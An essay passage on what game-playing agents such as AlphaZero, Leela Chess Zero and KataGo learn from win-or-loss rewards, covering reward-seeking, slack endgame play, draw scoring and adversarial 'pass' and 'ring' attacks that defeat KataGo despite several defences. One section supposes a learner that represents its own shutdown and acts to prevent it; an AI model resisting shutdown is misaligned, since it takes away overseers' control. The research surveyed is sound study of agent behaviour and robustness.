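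*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. One of its examples is AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go from its reward for the result alone, although researchers had studied them as distinct problems. It also learned to play safe when ahead. On this account, avoiding losing positions is another ability that serves the reward.

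*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues against relying on a single number for reward and defends methods that keep several objectives separate. For a program rewarded only for winning, however, a more relevant question is whether the trained program itself aims at reward. Silver and colleagues leave that open in *Reward is enough*, which discusses the problem an agent has to solve and explicitly sets aside the nature of the agent.

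Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In one of Turner's examples, a trainer presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later discovers how the button works, training has given it no particular tendency to press it, because thoughts about the button have never led to a reward.

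Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a target that is always the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as obtaining reward. Evolution likewise selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. This shows that training on reward does not automatically produce reward-seeking, but it does not rule reward-seeking out. Turner accepts that training could reinforce thoughts about reward in an agent that already has them. Turner later limited the essay's scope to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the environment, which excludes AlphaZero.

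Turner's test cannot settle the matter for chess, because a win and a reward of +1 always occur together. How the program chooses its moves is more informative. In the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, one reply argues that AlphaZero does optimise reward, since its search favours moves with a high average of predicted and actual results. The reply says the actual results come from random games played to the end, but AlphaZero dropped that feature of AlphaGo. AlphaZero's search uses the network's predictions unless a simulation reaches the end of the game, in which case it uses the actual result.

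Suppose someone reversed the rules after training, so that the checkmated player wins, but left the network unchanged. Near the end of a game, many simulations would reach checkmate and receive the new score, so AlphaZero would try to get itself mated. In the opening, almost no simulations would reach checkmate, so AlphaZero would rely on the network's old values and move towards positions from which it could mate its opponent. With unlimited search, every simulation could reach the end of the game, and the new rule would decide every move. AlphaZero therefore pursues the actual result as far as its search reaches, and beyond that it pursues whatever predicted a good result during training. It does this during a match even though it receives no reward and its network is not being trained.

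A policy without search depends more heavily on its past training. After the same change of rules, it would keep making its old moves at every stage of the game. The discussion gives a simpler example in which only the left of two levers pays. A network that receives no input learns to choose left, and it still chooses left if the payout moves to the right lever after training has stopped.

The result is different for a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. If the lever that gives reward changes often enough during training, the network can learn to switch levers after a few failures, and can still do so once its parameters are fixed. The same policy-gradient method has then produced a policy that tracks reward. A chess policy does not receive its past rewards as input, and checkmate counts as a win throughout its training, so it lacks the information to track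 reward and training does not favor doing so.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network might still look ahead internally without an external search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine similar to AlphaZero. They removed its search and studied the network alone, which receives a position and outputs move probabilities in a single pass. A slightly smaller Leela network playing this way reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network Jenner and colleagues studied learned from the search results of an earlier Leela model, so its training was one step removed from self-play.

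The researchers needed positions that were hard to solve by recognising familiar patterns. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much smaller network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers wanted to know whether Leela's preference for the knight move depended on the rook move that would follow.

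They made a small change to each position, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but barely affected the smaller network's output. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced its internal numbers (activations) for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. This technique, activation patching, shows whether the output depends on the information stored there.

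In layer 10 of 15, patching the square where the follow-up move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The researchers also patched the other squares, except the one they had altered and the one where the immediate move lands. Patching even the most influential of these in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

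Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which the information travelled. Leela is a transformer, which passes information between squares through components called attention heads. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the landing square of the follow-up move to that of the immediate move. Cutting only the connection between those two squares, one of 4,096 in the head, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. This effect was much larger than that of cutting all the head's other connections at once.

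Other heads connected squares in the pattern of a knight's, bishop's or rook's moves. When the researchers stopped these heads from passing on what the piece could do after the follow-up move in puzzles with longer solutions, the log odds of the correct immediate move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the landing square of the follow-up move from Leela's activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised network.

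The interventions are stronger evidence of look-ahead than the classifier is, because a network can contain information that it does not use. They also reduced Leela's estimate of its chance of winning, so look-ahead appears to affect its evaluation of positions as well as its choice of moves. Jenner and colleagues limit their claim to complex positions and do not know the exact algorithm.

The results are far from showing that Leela calculates a minimax value internally. That would require comparing several lines of play, and the researchers tested only one line in each puzzle. They did not find that the landing square of the opponent's reply was similarly important, and they are unsure why. The effects were also weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the player's first move. Since each puzzle offers the player a winning move, the experiment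 examines how the network finds wins, not whether the network rejects a tempting move because it has represented the loss that would follow.

### Neither survival nor fear

AlphaZero has no information from which to form a preference for staying alive, although a program that defends stubbornly against checkmate can look as if it has one. Its chess inputs describe the pieces, the side to move, castling rights, repetitions and move counts. They contain nothing about the program itself, the computer it runs on or what happens after the game, and its moves cannot affect any of those things.

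AlphaZero's incentives do not favour survival either. A win ends the game just as a loss does, so a player that valued continuing would avoid giving checkmate as well as receiving it. Learners that earn a positive reward at every step can behave this way, but AlphaZero earns nothing for prolonging a game. For matches against other programs, its developers set it to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%.

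The minimax argument would extend to survival if a learner could represent its own shutdown and act to prevent it. Such a learner might avoid being shut down during a game because shutdown led to a loss, but it might have no preference about being shut down after the game.

Fear is harder to assess, because there is no agreed way to detect it in a program. A negative value such as −0.9 depends on the scoring convention, so it cannot by itself be a sign of fear. If a designer scored losses as 0 instead of −1 and adjusted the search to match, the same position would have a value of 0.05 and the program would play the same moves. Avoiding losing positions cannot by itself be a sign of fear either, since the comparison of expected results fully explains it. This avoidance therefore gives us no reason to think that the program feels anything, though that does not prove it feels nothing.

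## What a win-or-loss reward leaves open: margin, speed and draws

When several moves all win, a reward for the result alone gives the learner no reason to prefer one over another, because the expected reward is the same for each. The same is true when every move loses. In both cases, something other than the reward determines which move the learner makes.

When winning moves have equal values, AlphaZero mostly keeps whatever preference it already has. Its search favours moves with high average values, so when those are equal, only the network's own move probabilities separate the moves. Wu observes that the search then divides its tries roughly in proportion to those probabilities. Suppose two moves both win, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Out of 100 tries, about 70 go to the first move and 30 to the second, so the training targets are again about 0.7 and 0.3, and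 fitting the network to them changes nothing. A preference that arose by accident early in training can therefore persist, although random noise in the games makes it drift.

Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, trained AlphaZero on variants of chess, including one that lets players capture their own pieces. Such captures can be useful, for instance when a pawn blocks an attack. In fast games, 87% of the pieces that AlphaZero captured from itself were pawns. About 1% were queens, and most of those captures were unnecessary and happened in winning positions. Losing the queen left the expected result close to +1, so the reward gave AlphaZero little reason to avoid it.

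Such a move is a fault if the designer wanted more than the win, or if the program was wrong to treat the win as safe. If neither is true, it only looks bad to human players.

### Surplus points

In Go, a win by half a point earns the same reward as a win by fifty. AlphaGo sometimes played endgame moves that gave up points for nothing, and Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, trace this to its win-or-loss reward. They model the probability of winning with a lead of m points as

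1 / (1 + exp(−βm)),

where β is larger when the lead is more certain. Take β = 0.5. A move that cuts a lead of 20 points to 15 lowers the probability of winning from 99.995% to 99.945%, and a tiny error in the network's estimate can hide that difference. If the lead is only 2 points, a move that costs the same 5 points lowers the probability from 73% to 18%. The program therefore has good reason to look after its points in a close game and almost none in a won one.

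Giving up points can be good play. Suppose a safe move guarantees a half-point win, while a risky move wins by 20 points nine times out of ten and loses otherwise. A player who wants only to win should choose the safe move. Many of AlphaGo's concessions may have looked weak only because human players treat a large margin as a sign of skill.

That defence depends on the program judging the position correctly. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, report that slack moves can occasionally erode an advantage until the result changes. A program that loses a won game this way has failed even by the win-or-loss measure. Spare points protect against errors in the network's estimates, but the program cannot value that protection properly if its estimates leave out the risk.

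### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo lost the fourth game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, and its play deteriorated sharply once its chance of winning dropped. Kierulf (2016), in *Wishful Thinking*, singled out moves 87 and 161, both threats that Lee could easily refute. Such threats either lose points or use up future opportunities.

One explanation is that the reward was flat. If every move seemed to lose, the reward gave AlphaGo no basis for preferring a two-point loss to a twenty-point loss. This explains why it gave away points, but not why the bad moves were threats. With no preference between moves, the program would fall back on the patterns its network had learned from human games and self-play, which would usually produce normal-looking moves.

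Kierulf, who develops a Go program called SmartGo, blamed the search. A tree search averages over the opponent's replies, including replies that no competent opponent would make. Suppose a quiet move is worth −0.80 to AlphaGo. A threat is worth −0.82 if the opponent answers it and +0.90 if the opponent ignores it. Lee would certainly answer, so the threat is the worse move. But if the search spends 5% of its tries on replies that ignore the threat, its average is

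0.95 × (−0.82) + 0.05 × 0.90 = −0.734,

and the threat looks better than the quiet move. Kierulf thought that AlphaGo's value network would have recognised the exchange as bad, but had no way to overrule the quick simulated games that the search also used.

Kierulf's explanation fits these moves better, but the two are compatible. A small averaging error usually matters little in a close game, because the real differences between moves outweigh it. In a lost game, little besides that error separates the moves, and a reward that ignores the margin does not penalize wasted points. Kierulf inferred this from the moves and from general knowledge of such programs, not from AlphaGo's internal numbers, so it is only a plausible reconstruction.

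The threats were bad moves even if only winning mattered, because Lee could still have made a mistake and AlphaGo was using up the opportunities that might have led to one. Wu notes that strong players look for complications when they are losing, but a threat with an obvious answer does not complicate the game.

Kierulf suggested adjusting the komi, the bonus points that compensate the second player, as SmartGo already did. A program six points behind can add seven points to its own score and then look for moves that keep the actual deficit below seven. These tend to be sound moves that leave it well placed if the opponent errs. Kierulf doubted that this would work well for AlphaGo, because its value network had learned to judge who was winning but not by how much.

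### Putting a price on points

Wu gave KataGo a direct incentive to score more points. Besides predicting the score during training, KataGo uses it to choose moves. For a final score difference of x points, its search tries to maximise

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second term rises with the score but levels off at both ends. The number b is the width of the board, c sets how much the score matters, and x₀ is the score at which the curve is steepest.

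On a full-sized board (b = 19), with x₀ = 0 and c = 0.5, a win by half a point is worth about 1.008, a win by 20 points about 1.258, and a win by 40 about 1.359. The second 20 points therefore add much less than the first. A loss by half a point is worth about −1.008 and a loss by 20 about −1.258, so a losing program has a reason to keep the score close.

This incentive can lead KataGo to risk a certain win for a larger margin. Suppose it can choose between a certain win by half a point and a gamble that either wins by 20 points or loses by half a point. Under the formula, it should gamble if its chance of losing is below about 11%. Wu reduced c from 0.5 to 0.4 after the first two days of the main training run, which lowered that threshold to about 9%. A designer who cared only about winning would want KataGo to take the certain win in both cases.

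The curve would stop helping in lopsided games if x₀ stayed at zero. A program 60 points ahead would gain only about 0.007 from five more points. KataGo therefore sets x₀ at the start of every search to the average score its network predicts. With x₀ = 60, the same five points add about 0.082. This also discourages long shots, because very large gains or losses relative to the expected score add little.

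Wu introduced the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps. Someone who asks for the best endgame move wants to know which one keeps the most points, so being told that several moves win doesn't help. For this purpose, failing to maximise points would be a fault in AlphaGo, even if it never lost a game as a result.

Morandin and colleagues doubted that the score itself would work as a reward for their program, SAI, because a one-point difference can change the winner and make training unstable. SAI's network instead estimates the program's lead and the steepness β of the winning-probability curve. From these, SAI can calculate its chance of winning with any number of bonus or penalty points. When it is far ahead, it can evaluate moves as if it had to overcome a penalty, which shifts the calculation from the flat end of the curve to the steep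 middle. At the most extreme setting, it always treats the game as even and keeps playing for more points.

A finished game shows only who won with one komi, so it gives little information about the shape of the curve. Morandin and colleagues therefore restarted some training games from intermediate positions, each with a new komi that the network estimated to be fair. On a 9×9 board, SAI beat a professional-level player despite a six-point penalty, and it played fewer suboptimal moves than Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero.

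### Ranking results without a fixed scale

Schmidt and colleagues tried to avoid deciding how much a larger or faster win should be worth. Their method needs only a ranking of outcomes, such as a fast win above a slow win, then a draw, a slow loss and a fast loss. After each game, the reward is the fraction of recent training games with a worse outcome for that side, so a win that ranks above 80% of them earns 0.8. As the players improve, the same win may earn less.

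The designer no longer has to choose the reward numbers, but they still determine which risks the learner will take. Suppose a fast win beats 90% of recent games, a slow win beats 70% and a loss beats 20%. A learner that maximises its expected reward will prefer a gamble between a fast win and a loss to a certain slow win whenever the chance of the fast win is above about 71%. Schmidt and colleagues offer an optional bonus that widens the gap between wins and losses, but the designer has to choose its size.

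The method was tested on a simple game with two chess kings on a board three squares wide and nine long. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the far end, and the game is a draw if it goes on too long. In one position, one move wins in 11 turns and another in 15, counting both players' turns. Both moves earn the same reward if a win is worth +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

Agents trained on that plain reward took time to unlearn moves that let the game run out against a perfect player. Even at the end of training, they did not hold out as long as possible in lost positions. The ranking method started slowly, when it had no past games to compare with, but it learned to play quickly without a hand-tuned reward. The test scored every agent partly on speed, so the plain agents got some of their poor marks for lacking a preference that their reward did not encourage. The timeouts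 are more serious, because an agent that keeps choosing moves that preserve a win but never finishes the game ends up with a draw.

### Wins that take too long

Chess players noticed the same habit in Leela Chess Zero. In May 2020 Oliver Brausch, who wrote the chess engine OliThink, posted a game between Leela and Stockfish in the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2018). Brausch considered the game won for Leela from move 40, but it lasted until move 192. On move 135, Leela promoted a pawn to a rook instead of a queen. On move 143, it gave up its last knight, leaving itself with a king and rook against Stockfish's bare king. With best play, that ending takes at most 16 moves to win, but Leela took 49.

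The 50-move draw rule counts from the last capture or pawn move, and by that count Leela gave checkmate with one move to spare. Its evaluations suggest why it finished the game then. Just after the last capture, it rated its advantage at about +70 pawns, but the figure fell to about +7 by move 183 as it moved its king and rook around. Its search had presumably begun to find draws, so moving pieces without making progress no longer had the same expected result as making progress.

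Brausch chose this one game as an illustration but described the pattern as typical of Leela's won endgames. The wasted moves did not change the result, and Brausch found them funny, as if Leela were torturing its opponent. In the same thread, a user complained that Leela had failed to win an endgame against another engine in 2018. The complaint is weak evidence that slow play leads to missed wins, because it concerned an exchange of pieces, and another user said that a bug had affected the 50-move rule during most of that version's training.

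Endgame tablebases, which list the result of every position with only a few pieces, assuming best play, provide a firmer test. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) compared Leela's moves with the tablebases in three- and four-piece endings, using positions where a wrong move could change the result. A strong Leela network made no mistakes in 24,692 positions with king and rook against king, even without search. With 400 simulations per move, it made 46 mistakes in about 1.6 million positions with queen against rook, and 423 in about 4.7 million with one pawn on each side.

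Leela's slow win with a king and rook therefore probably reflects a lack of preference for faster wins more than a lack of knowledge, although Brausch used an earlier version of the program. But Haque and colleagues counted any move that preserved the result as correct, however slow. A program that shuffled its rook forever could get a perfect score on their test and never win a game. They left for future work the question of how often Leela would run into the 50-move rule.

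The mistakes counted in the study are faults by any standard, because they turned wins into draws or draws into losses. In queen-against-rook endgames, the mistakes that remained after search occurred only in positions where the result was many moves away. In one position, Leela preferred a drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations, then switched to a winning one.

To address the shuffling, Leela's developers added an output that predicts how many moves remain in the game, announced in Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) six days before Brausch's game. The search can use this prediction to favour shorter games when Leela is ahead and longer ones when it is behind. The developers also hoped to use it in training games so that the network itself would learn not to shuffle. Early users reported that it greatly reduced the shuffling but did not eliminate it. Because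 the search takes game length into account only when one side has a clear advantage, it should rarely sacrifice winning chances for speed.

### Discounting

A designer can also build a preference for speed into the reward by discounting, which multiplies it by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every move that passes before it arrives. The formula for the value of a position becomes

V(s) = max over moves of −γV(s′),

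and a result z that is n moves away is worth γⁿz. With γ = 0.99, a loss 10 moves away is worth −0.90 and one 50 moves away −0.61, so a losing player does better to hold out. For wins, the corresponding values are +0.90 and +0.61, so a winning player does better to finish the game.

Discounting also makes the learner accept some risk of losing in order to win sooner. With γ = 0.99, it would give up a certain win in 50 moves for a game that ends in 10 if its chance of winning that game were above about 83%. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the threshold to about 98%. But the difference in discounted reward between winning in 10 moves and winning in 50 then falls from 0.30 to 0.04, and errors in the network's estimates can more easily hide it.

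AlphaZero's developers did not use discounting for the chess variants, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that AlphaZero would therefore not play the fastest winning sequence. This did not matter for finding out who wins, but it affected their measurement of whether new rules would make games longer. Because AlphaZero did not win as quickly as possible, its game lengths were only upper bounds.

### What a draw is worth

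A draw worth 0 is halfway between a win at +1 and a loss at −1. Chess tournaments usually score draws the same way, at half a point. If a tournament gave three points for a win and one for a draw, the matching rewards would be +1 for a win, −⅓ for a draw and −1 for a loss. Both players would then have more reason to avoid a draw, and the game would no longer be zero-sum.

A single expected result also cannot distinguish a certain draw from an even chance of winning or losing. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* reports that Leela's networks have predicted the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately since July 2019. In one drawn game from an engine championship, Stockfish rated the position at exactly 0 from move 22, while Leela put the chance of a draw below 50% until about move 50.

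These predictions affect Leela's play only if the search uses them. Suppose one move leads to a win 10% of the time, a draw 85% and a loss 5%, while another leads to a win 40% of the time, a draw 22% and a loss 38%. With draws worth 0, the safer move is worth +0.05 and the riskier one +0.02. If a draw counts as a loss, the values are −0.80 and −0.20, and Leela should choose the riskier move. Under ordinary chess scoring, the safer move is the correct choice, even if spectators would have preferred the other.

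In 2020, Leela's developers added a setting that changes the value of a draw. They also trained a test network entirely on Armageddon games, in which a draw counts as a win for Black. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* describes both as less successful than hoped. The draw setting had little effect on Leela's choice of openings. In Armageddon, White's chances of winning were too slim when strong modern engines played each other. Changing the score of a draw therefore removed one source of indifference but introduced another, because White's reward was almost always the same.

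A later setting, contempt, accounts for the difference in strength between the players. Self-play teaches a network what to expect against an equal opponent, but a drawish position may offer good winning chances against a weaker one. Contempt adjusts the win, draw and loss probabilities accordingly. It can therefore correct a wrong expectation as well as suit users who prefer lively chess, though the developers warn that strong settings gradually lead to overplay. Contempt does not change the network's move probabilities, so they recommend searching at least 10,000 positions to let the adjusted values outweigh them.

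Tomašev and colleagues changed the rules instead. They trained AlphaZero separately on ordinary chess and nine variants, then generated 10,000 games of each at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute. In one variant, stalemate was a win. Stalemate occurs when the player to move has no legal move but is not in check. In ordinary chess it is a draw, and players in lost positions often try to reach it.

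This removed a way to escape defeat, but it barely affected the number of draws. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the published version of the study, reports 2.4% fewer draws than in ordinary chess at one second per move and 0.8% fewer at one minute. In *AlphaZero, Vladimir Kramnik and reinventing chess*, McGourty (2020) quotes Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, as somewhat surprised by this. He explained that players can save many of the same endgames by other means.

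Changing how the pieces move had a larger effect. In Torpedo, the most decisive variant, pawns can advance two squares at any time. White scored 54.0% in its one-minute games, compared with 50.8% in ordinary chess. In every variant, including Torpedo, longer thinking time led to more draws. A high draw rate may therefore result from accurate play in a balanced game, and if a designer finds it dull, the problem is more with the rules than with the learner.

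The stalemate variant also gave AlphaZero two equally good ways to win. In the fast games, 37% of its wins came by stalemate, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that it often stalemated its opponent when it could have given checkmate. With a king and queen against a king, for example, both endings earned +1. This was not a fault under the new rules, but it means that the 37% greatly overstates the share of wins that the rule created.

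## Positions that self-play does not cover

Moves that waste points or time usually leave the result unchanged. A self-play program can also make moves that lose the game, even against far weaker opponents. It learns the value of positions from its own games, so it may not learn to avoid kinds of loss that don't occur in them.

The exact values in the stones game depended on starting from every pile size. Suppose instead that every game starts with five stones and the learner, playing both sides, always takes two first, which is the right move. The next player faces three stones and the one after that faces one or two, so nobody ever faces four. If the learner would wrongly take two stones from four, the mistake never shows up in self-play. An opponent who moves first can then win by taking one stone, leaving four. That move would lose against good play, but the learner replies by taking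 two, and the opponent takes the last two.

Self-play programs add noise to reach more positions. Wu explains that in KataGo's training searches, random noise supplies a quarter of each first move's probability. In a small game with piles of stones, that much noise would soon produce a pile of four. Go is much harder to cover because it has about 10¹⁷² possible states, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023). An unusual formation may take dozens of coordinated moves to build, so occasional random moves will almost never produce it.

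### What the theory promises

In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other keeps theirs. Each of these strategies is unexploitable, meaning that no opponent can do better against it on average than if both sides played optimally. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to such strategies.

In one of these versions, fictitious play, each player finds the best reply to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Suppose the record in rock-paper-scissors contains one rock and three papers. Against that mixture, scissors earns +0.5 on average, paper +0.25 and rock −0.75, so the learner adds scissors to the record. Over many rounds, the record approaches one third of each, which no opponent can beat on average.

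A learner that trains only to beat its latest version keeps returning to earlier strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, it learns paper to beat rock, scissors to beat paper, and then rock to beat scissors. Every version beats the one before, so comparing each version with its predecessor doesn't reveal the problem. In KataGo's original training run, a new network had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one, and a learner that cycled in this way would pass that test every time. The project now rates its networks in games against a variety of others "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", according to its training site.

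The proof of convergence for fictitious play assumes that the learner can find a best reply among all possible strategies, average over its whole history and continue indefinitely. KataGo instead improves on its recent play. It runs a limited search in the positions that come up and relies on its network to generalise to the rest.

A strategy's exploitability is how much better the best possible opponent would do against it than if both sides played perfectly. Nobody can calculate this for Go, but any successful opponent provides a lower bound. Suppose an opponent plays half its games with each colour and wins 97% of them. Scoring a win as 1 and a loss as −1, its average result is 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. Perfect play would average 0 over the two colours, so the exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

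### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues tried to train such an opponent, which they call an adversary. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal parameters.

The adversary's search also differed from the search used in self-play, where a program can predict its opponent's moves with its own network because the opponent is a copy of itself. Whenever the adversary's search reached a position with KataGo to move, it sampled a move from KataGo's network instead of using its own. The adversary could therefore find a move that was bad in general but good against KataGo.

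An untrained adversary would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so Wang and colleagues started training against earlier versions of KataGo and switched to a stronger one each time the adversary won more than half its games. For the second of their two adversaries, they then gradually increased KataGo's search as well. Both adversaries learned by playing against KataGo rather than copies of themselves, so their training was not self-play.

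### Passing too early

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end games when the score was against it. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree which stones are "dead", meaning that they could not escape capture, and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these matches instead count the board as it stands, so a few dead stones inside an area can deny its owner the points. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost.

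This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. In 247 of 250 sampled games, KataGo passed and lost. After KataGo's last move, its estimated chance of winning was always above 99.5% and its predicted margin of victory averaged about 134 points, but it lost one move later by an average of 86 points.

The human convention explains why the final position looks won to a human player, but Wang and colleagues reject it as the reason KataGo passed. They had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and its training had used the computer rules at least as often as any other set. They conjecture that these positions were very unlike those in KataGo's self-play games. The adversary's own network, which was much smaller but had trained on such positions, predicted that the adversary would win 98.6%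 of the time, and it won 98.8%. A neural network can therefore judge these positions accurately if it has trained on enough of them.

KataGo also stopped losing to this adversary when it ran just 32 search simulations per move. Wang and colleagues blocked the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass until its only remaining moves were inside its own secure territory. The patched program won all 1,000 of its test games, but the patch created a new weakness. In some Go positions, whoever moves first loses stones, and a program that cannot pass may have to move first.

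### The ring of stones

When Wang and colleagues repeated their attack on the patched version of KataGo, the new adversary found a different weakness. It places a small group of stones that looks dead and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. The researchers' Go expert judged that a player with a few months' experience might find the moves to save the ring.

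Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with about 128 visits per move. With 4,096 visits, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the ring attack. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it as both Black and White, and a public version that played over 2,300 games on an online server ranked at about beginner level. This creates a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and even amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that such cycles should become rarer among strong players, but their result is a reason not to rely on that argument in Go. The cycle is evidence that the adversary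 wins by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing better Go. It does not mean that KataGo's training cycled through the same strategies.

Wu has suggested that the error comes from how the network counts a group's liberties, which are the empty points next to its stones. A group with no liberties is captured. Information about liberties may travel through the network from stone to stone, and in a ring it can return to where it started. The network might then count the same liberties repeatedly and rate the group as very safe. In one test, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring without changing who was winning or which move was best, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This supports the idea that the ring shape causes the error, but it does not confirm the details of Wu's explanation.

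Search helps less in these positions because the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture. Until a simulation reaches the capture, it relies on the same mistaken network values. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, each from the last point where it could still have won. Even with 1 billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

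People can also learn the attack. The team's Go expert studied the adversary's games, then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against the strongest KataGo bot available on the same server. The expert also won after giving the bot the enormous advantage of nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the method against several top programs.

### Variety in KataGo's training

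KataGo had these weaknesses even though its training was more varied than AlphaZero's. Wu randomised the komi and the rules on repeated positions and on capturing one's own stones, and played some games on smaller boards. The network receives each game's rules as input, so it can adapt its play to them. The training settings also include handicap games, in which one side starts with an advantage, and games that branch off from earlier ones.

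Developers can use the same flexibility to fill a gap they know about. *Updates and a New Run*, published by Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo, describes starting self-play games from positions in a notoriously difficult Go problem. The developers gave KataGo no information about which moves human experts preferred. They set the komi to KataGo's current estimate of a fair value, so that a single point could decide the result and training would reward precise play.

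Self-play games can also be less varied than the developers intend. KataGo's *Distributed Training* release notes describe a fix for a fault that the developers believed had limited this variety. The developers expected the fix to improve learning in the long run, particularly on small boards.

Randomised training is only a partial remedy because KataGo still plays both sides. Changing the komi or the board size gives neither side a reason to build a ring around a dead group, so the ring remains rare under every rule set. Developers cannot deliberately start games from a position they do not know is dangerous.

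### Why the defences failed

After the ring attack became public, Wu selected ring positions by hand and, from December 2022, started about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from them. By May 2023, the original adversary won only about 6% of its games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Its win rate against the old KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so training on the ring positions had changed KataGo's weakness without removing it.

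Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training, along with two others. They wanted a program that avoids losing blunders a human would not make and that is expensive to exploit. Their adversaries beat all three defences:

| Defence | Adversary | KataGo-style program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
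| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
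| Different network design | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary that won 56% of its games used a larger, more oblong ring. Training it and the adversaries it was based on took 9% as much computation as training KataGo. Human players find these variations of the ring equally easy to handle, but KataGo had learned to defend against particular rings without learning a rule that covered them all.

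The gift attack exploits a rule that forbids a move if it would recreate an earlier board position. KataGo offers the adversary two stones, apparently without accounting for the rule, which will prevent it from recapturing. KataGo had trained with this rule and received an input marking the moves the rule forbids. Similar shapes are usually harmless in ordinary games, which may be why KataGo never learned to treat this one differently. Randomising a rule during training teaches a program little about it if the rule rarely affects who wins.

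For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary, but the next one usually found another ring that worked. The defence did make exploitation harder at higher search levels, and the separately trained adversary in the table won only 4% of games when the defended program used 4,096 visits. The defended program was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of its games against the version of KataGo from which the training had started.

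The remaining defence was to change the network's design, in case that was causing the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore be poor at recognising a large ring. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached professional strength but was also vulnerable to the ring attack. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of their games at 512 visits. The retrained adversary used more than four times as much training computation as the transformer program.

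Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because playing only an opponent with the same strength and habits may discourage exploration. This is plausible, but they reached it mainly by ruling out convolutional networks as the cause. The other open-source Go programs they discuss use much the same training method, so there is no comparison with a similarly strong program trained in another way. They also do not rule out that the problem lies in deep learning more generally, or that a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

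Two suggested remedies are training against a population of different opponents and finding ways to generate attacks with less computation. In one set of repeated training runs, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

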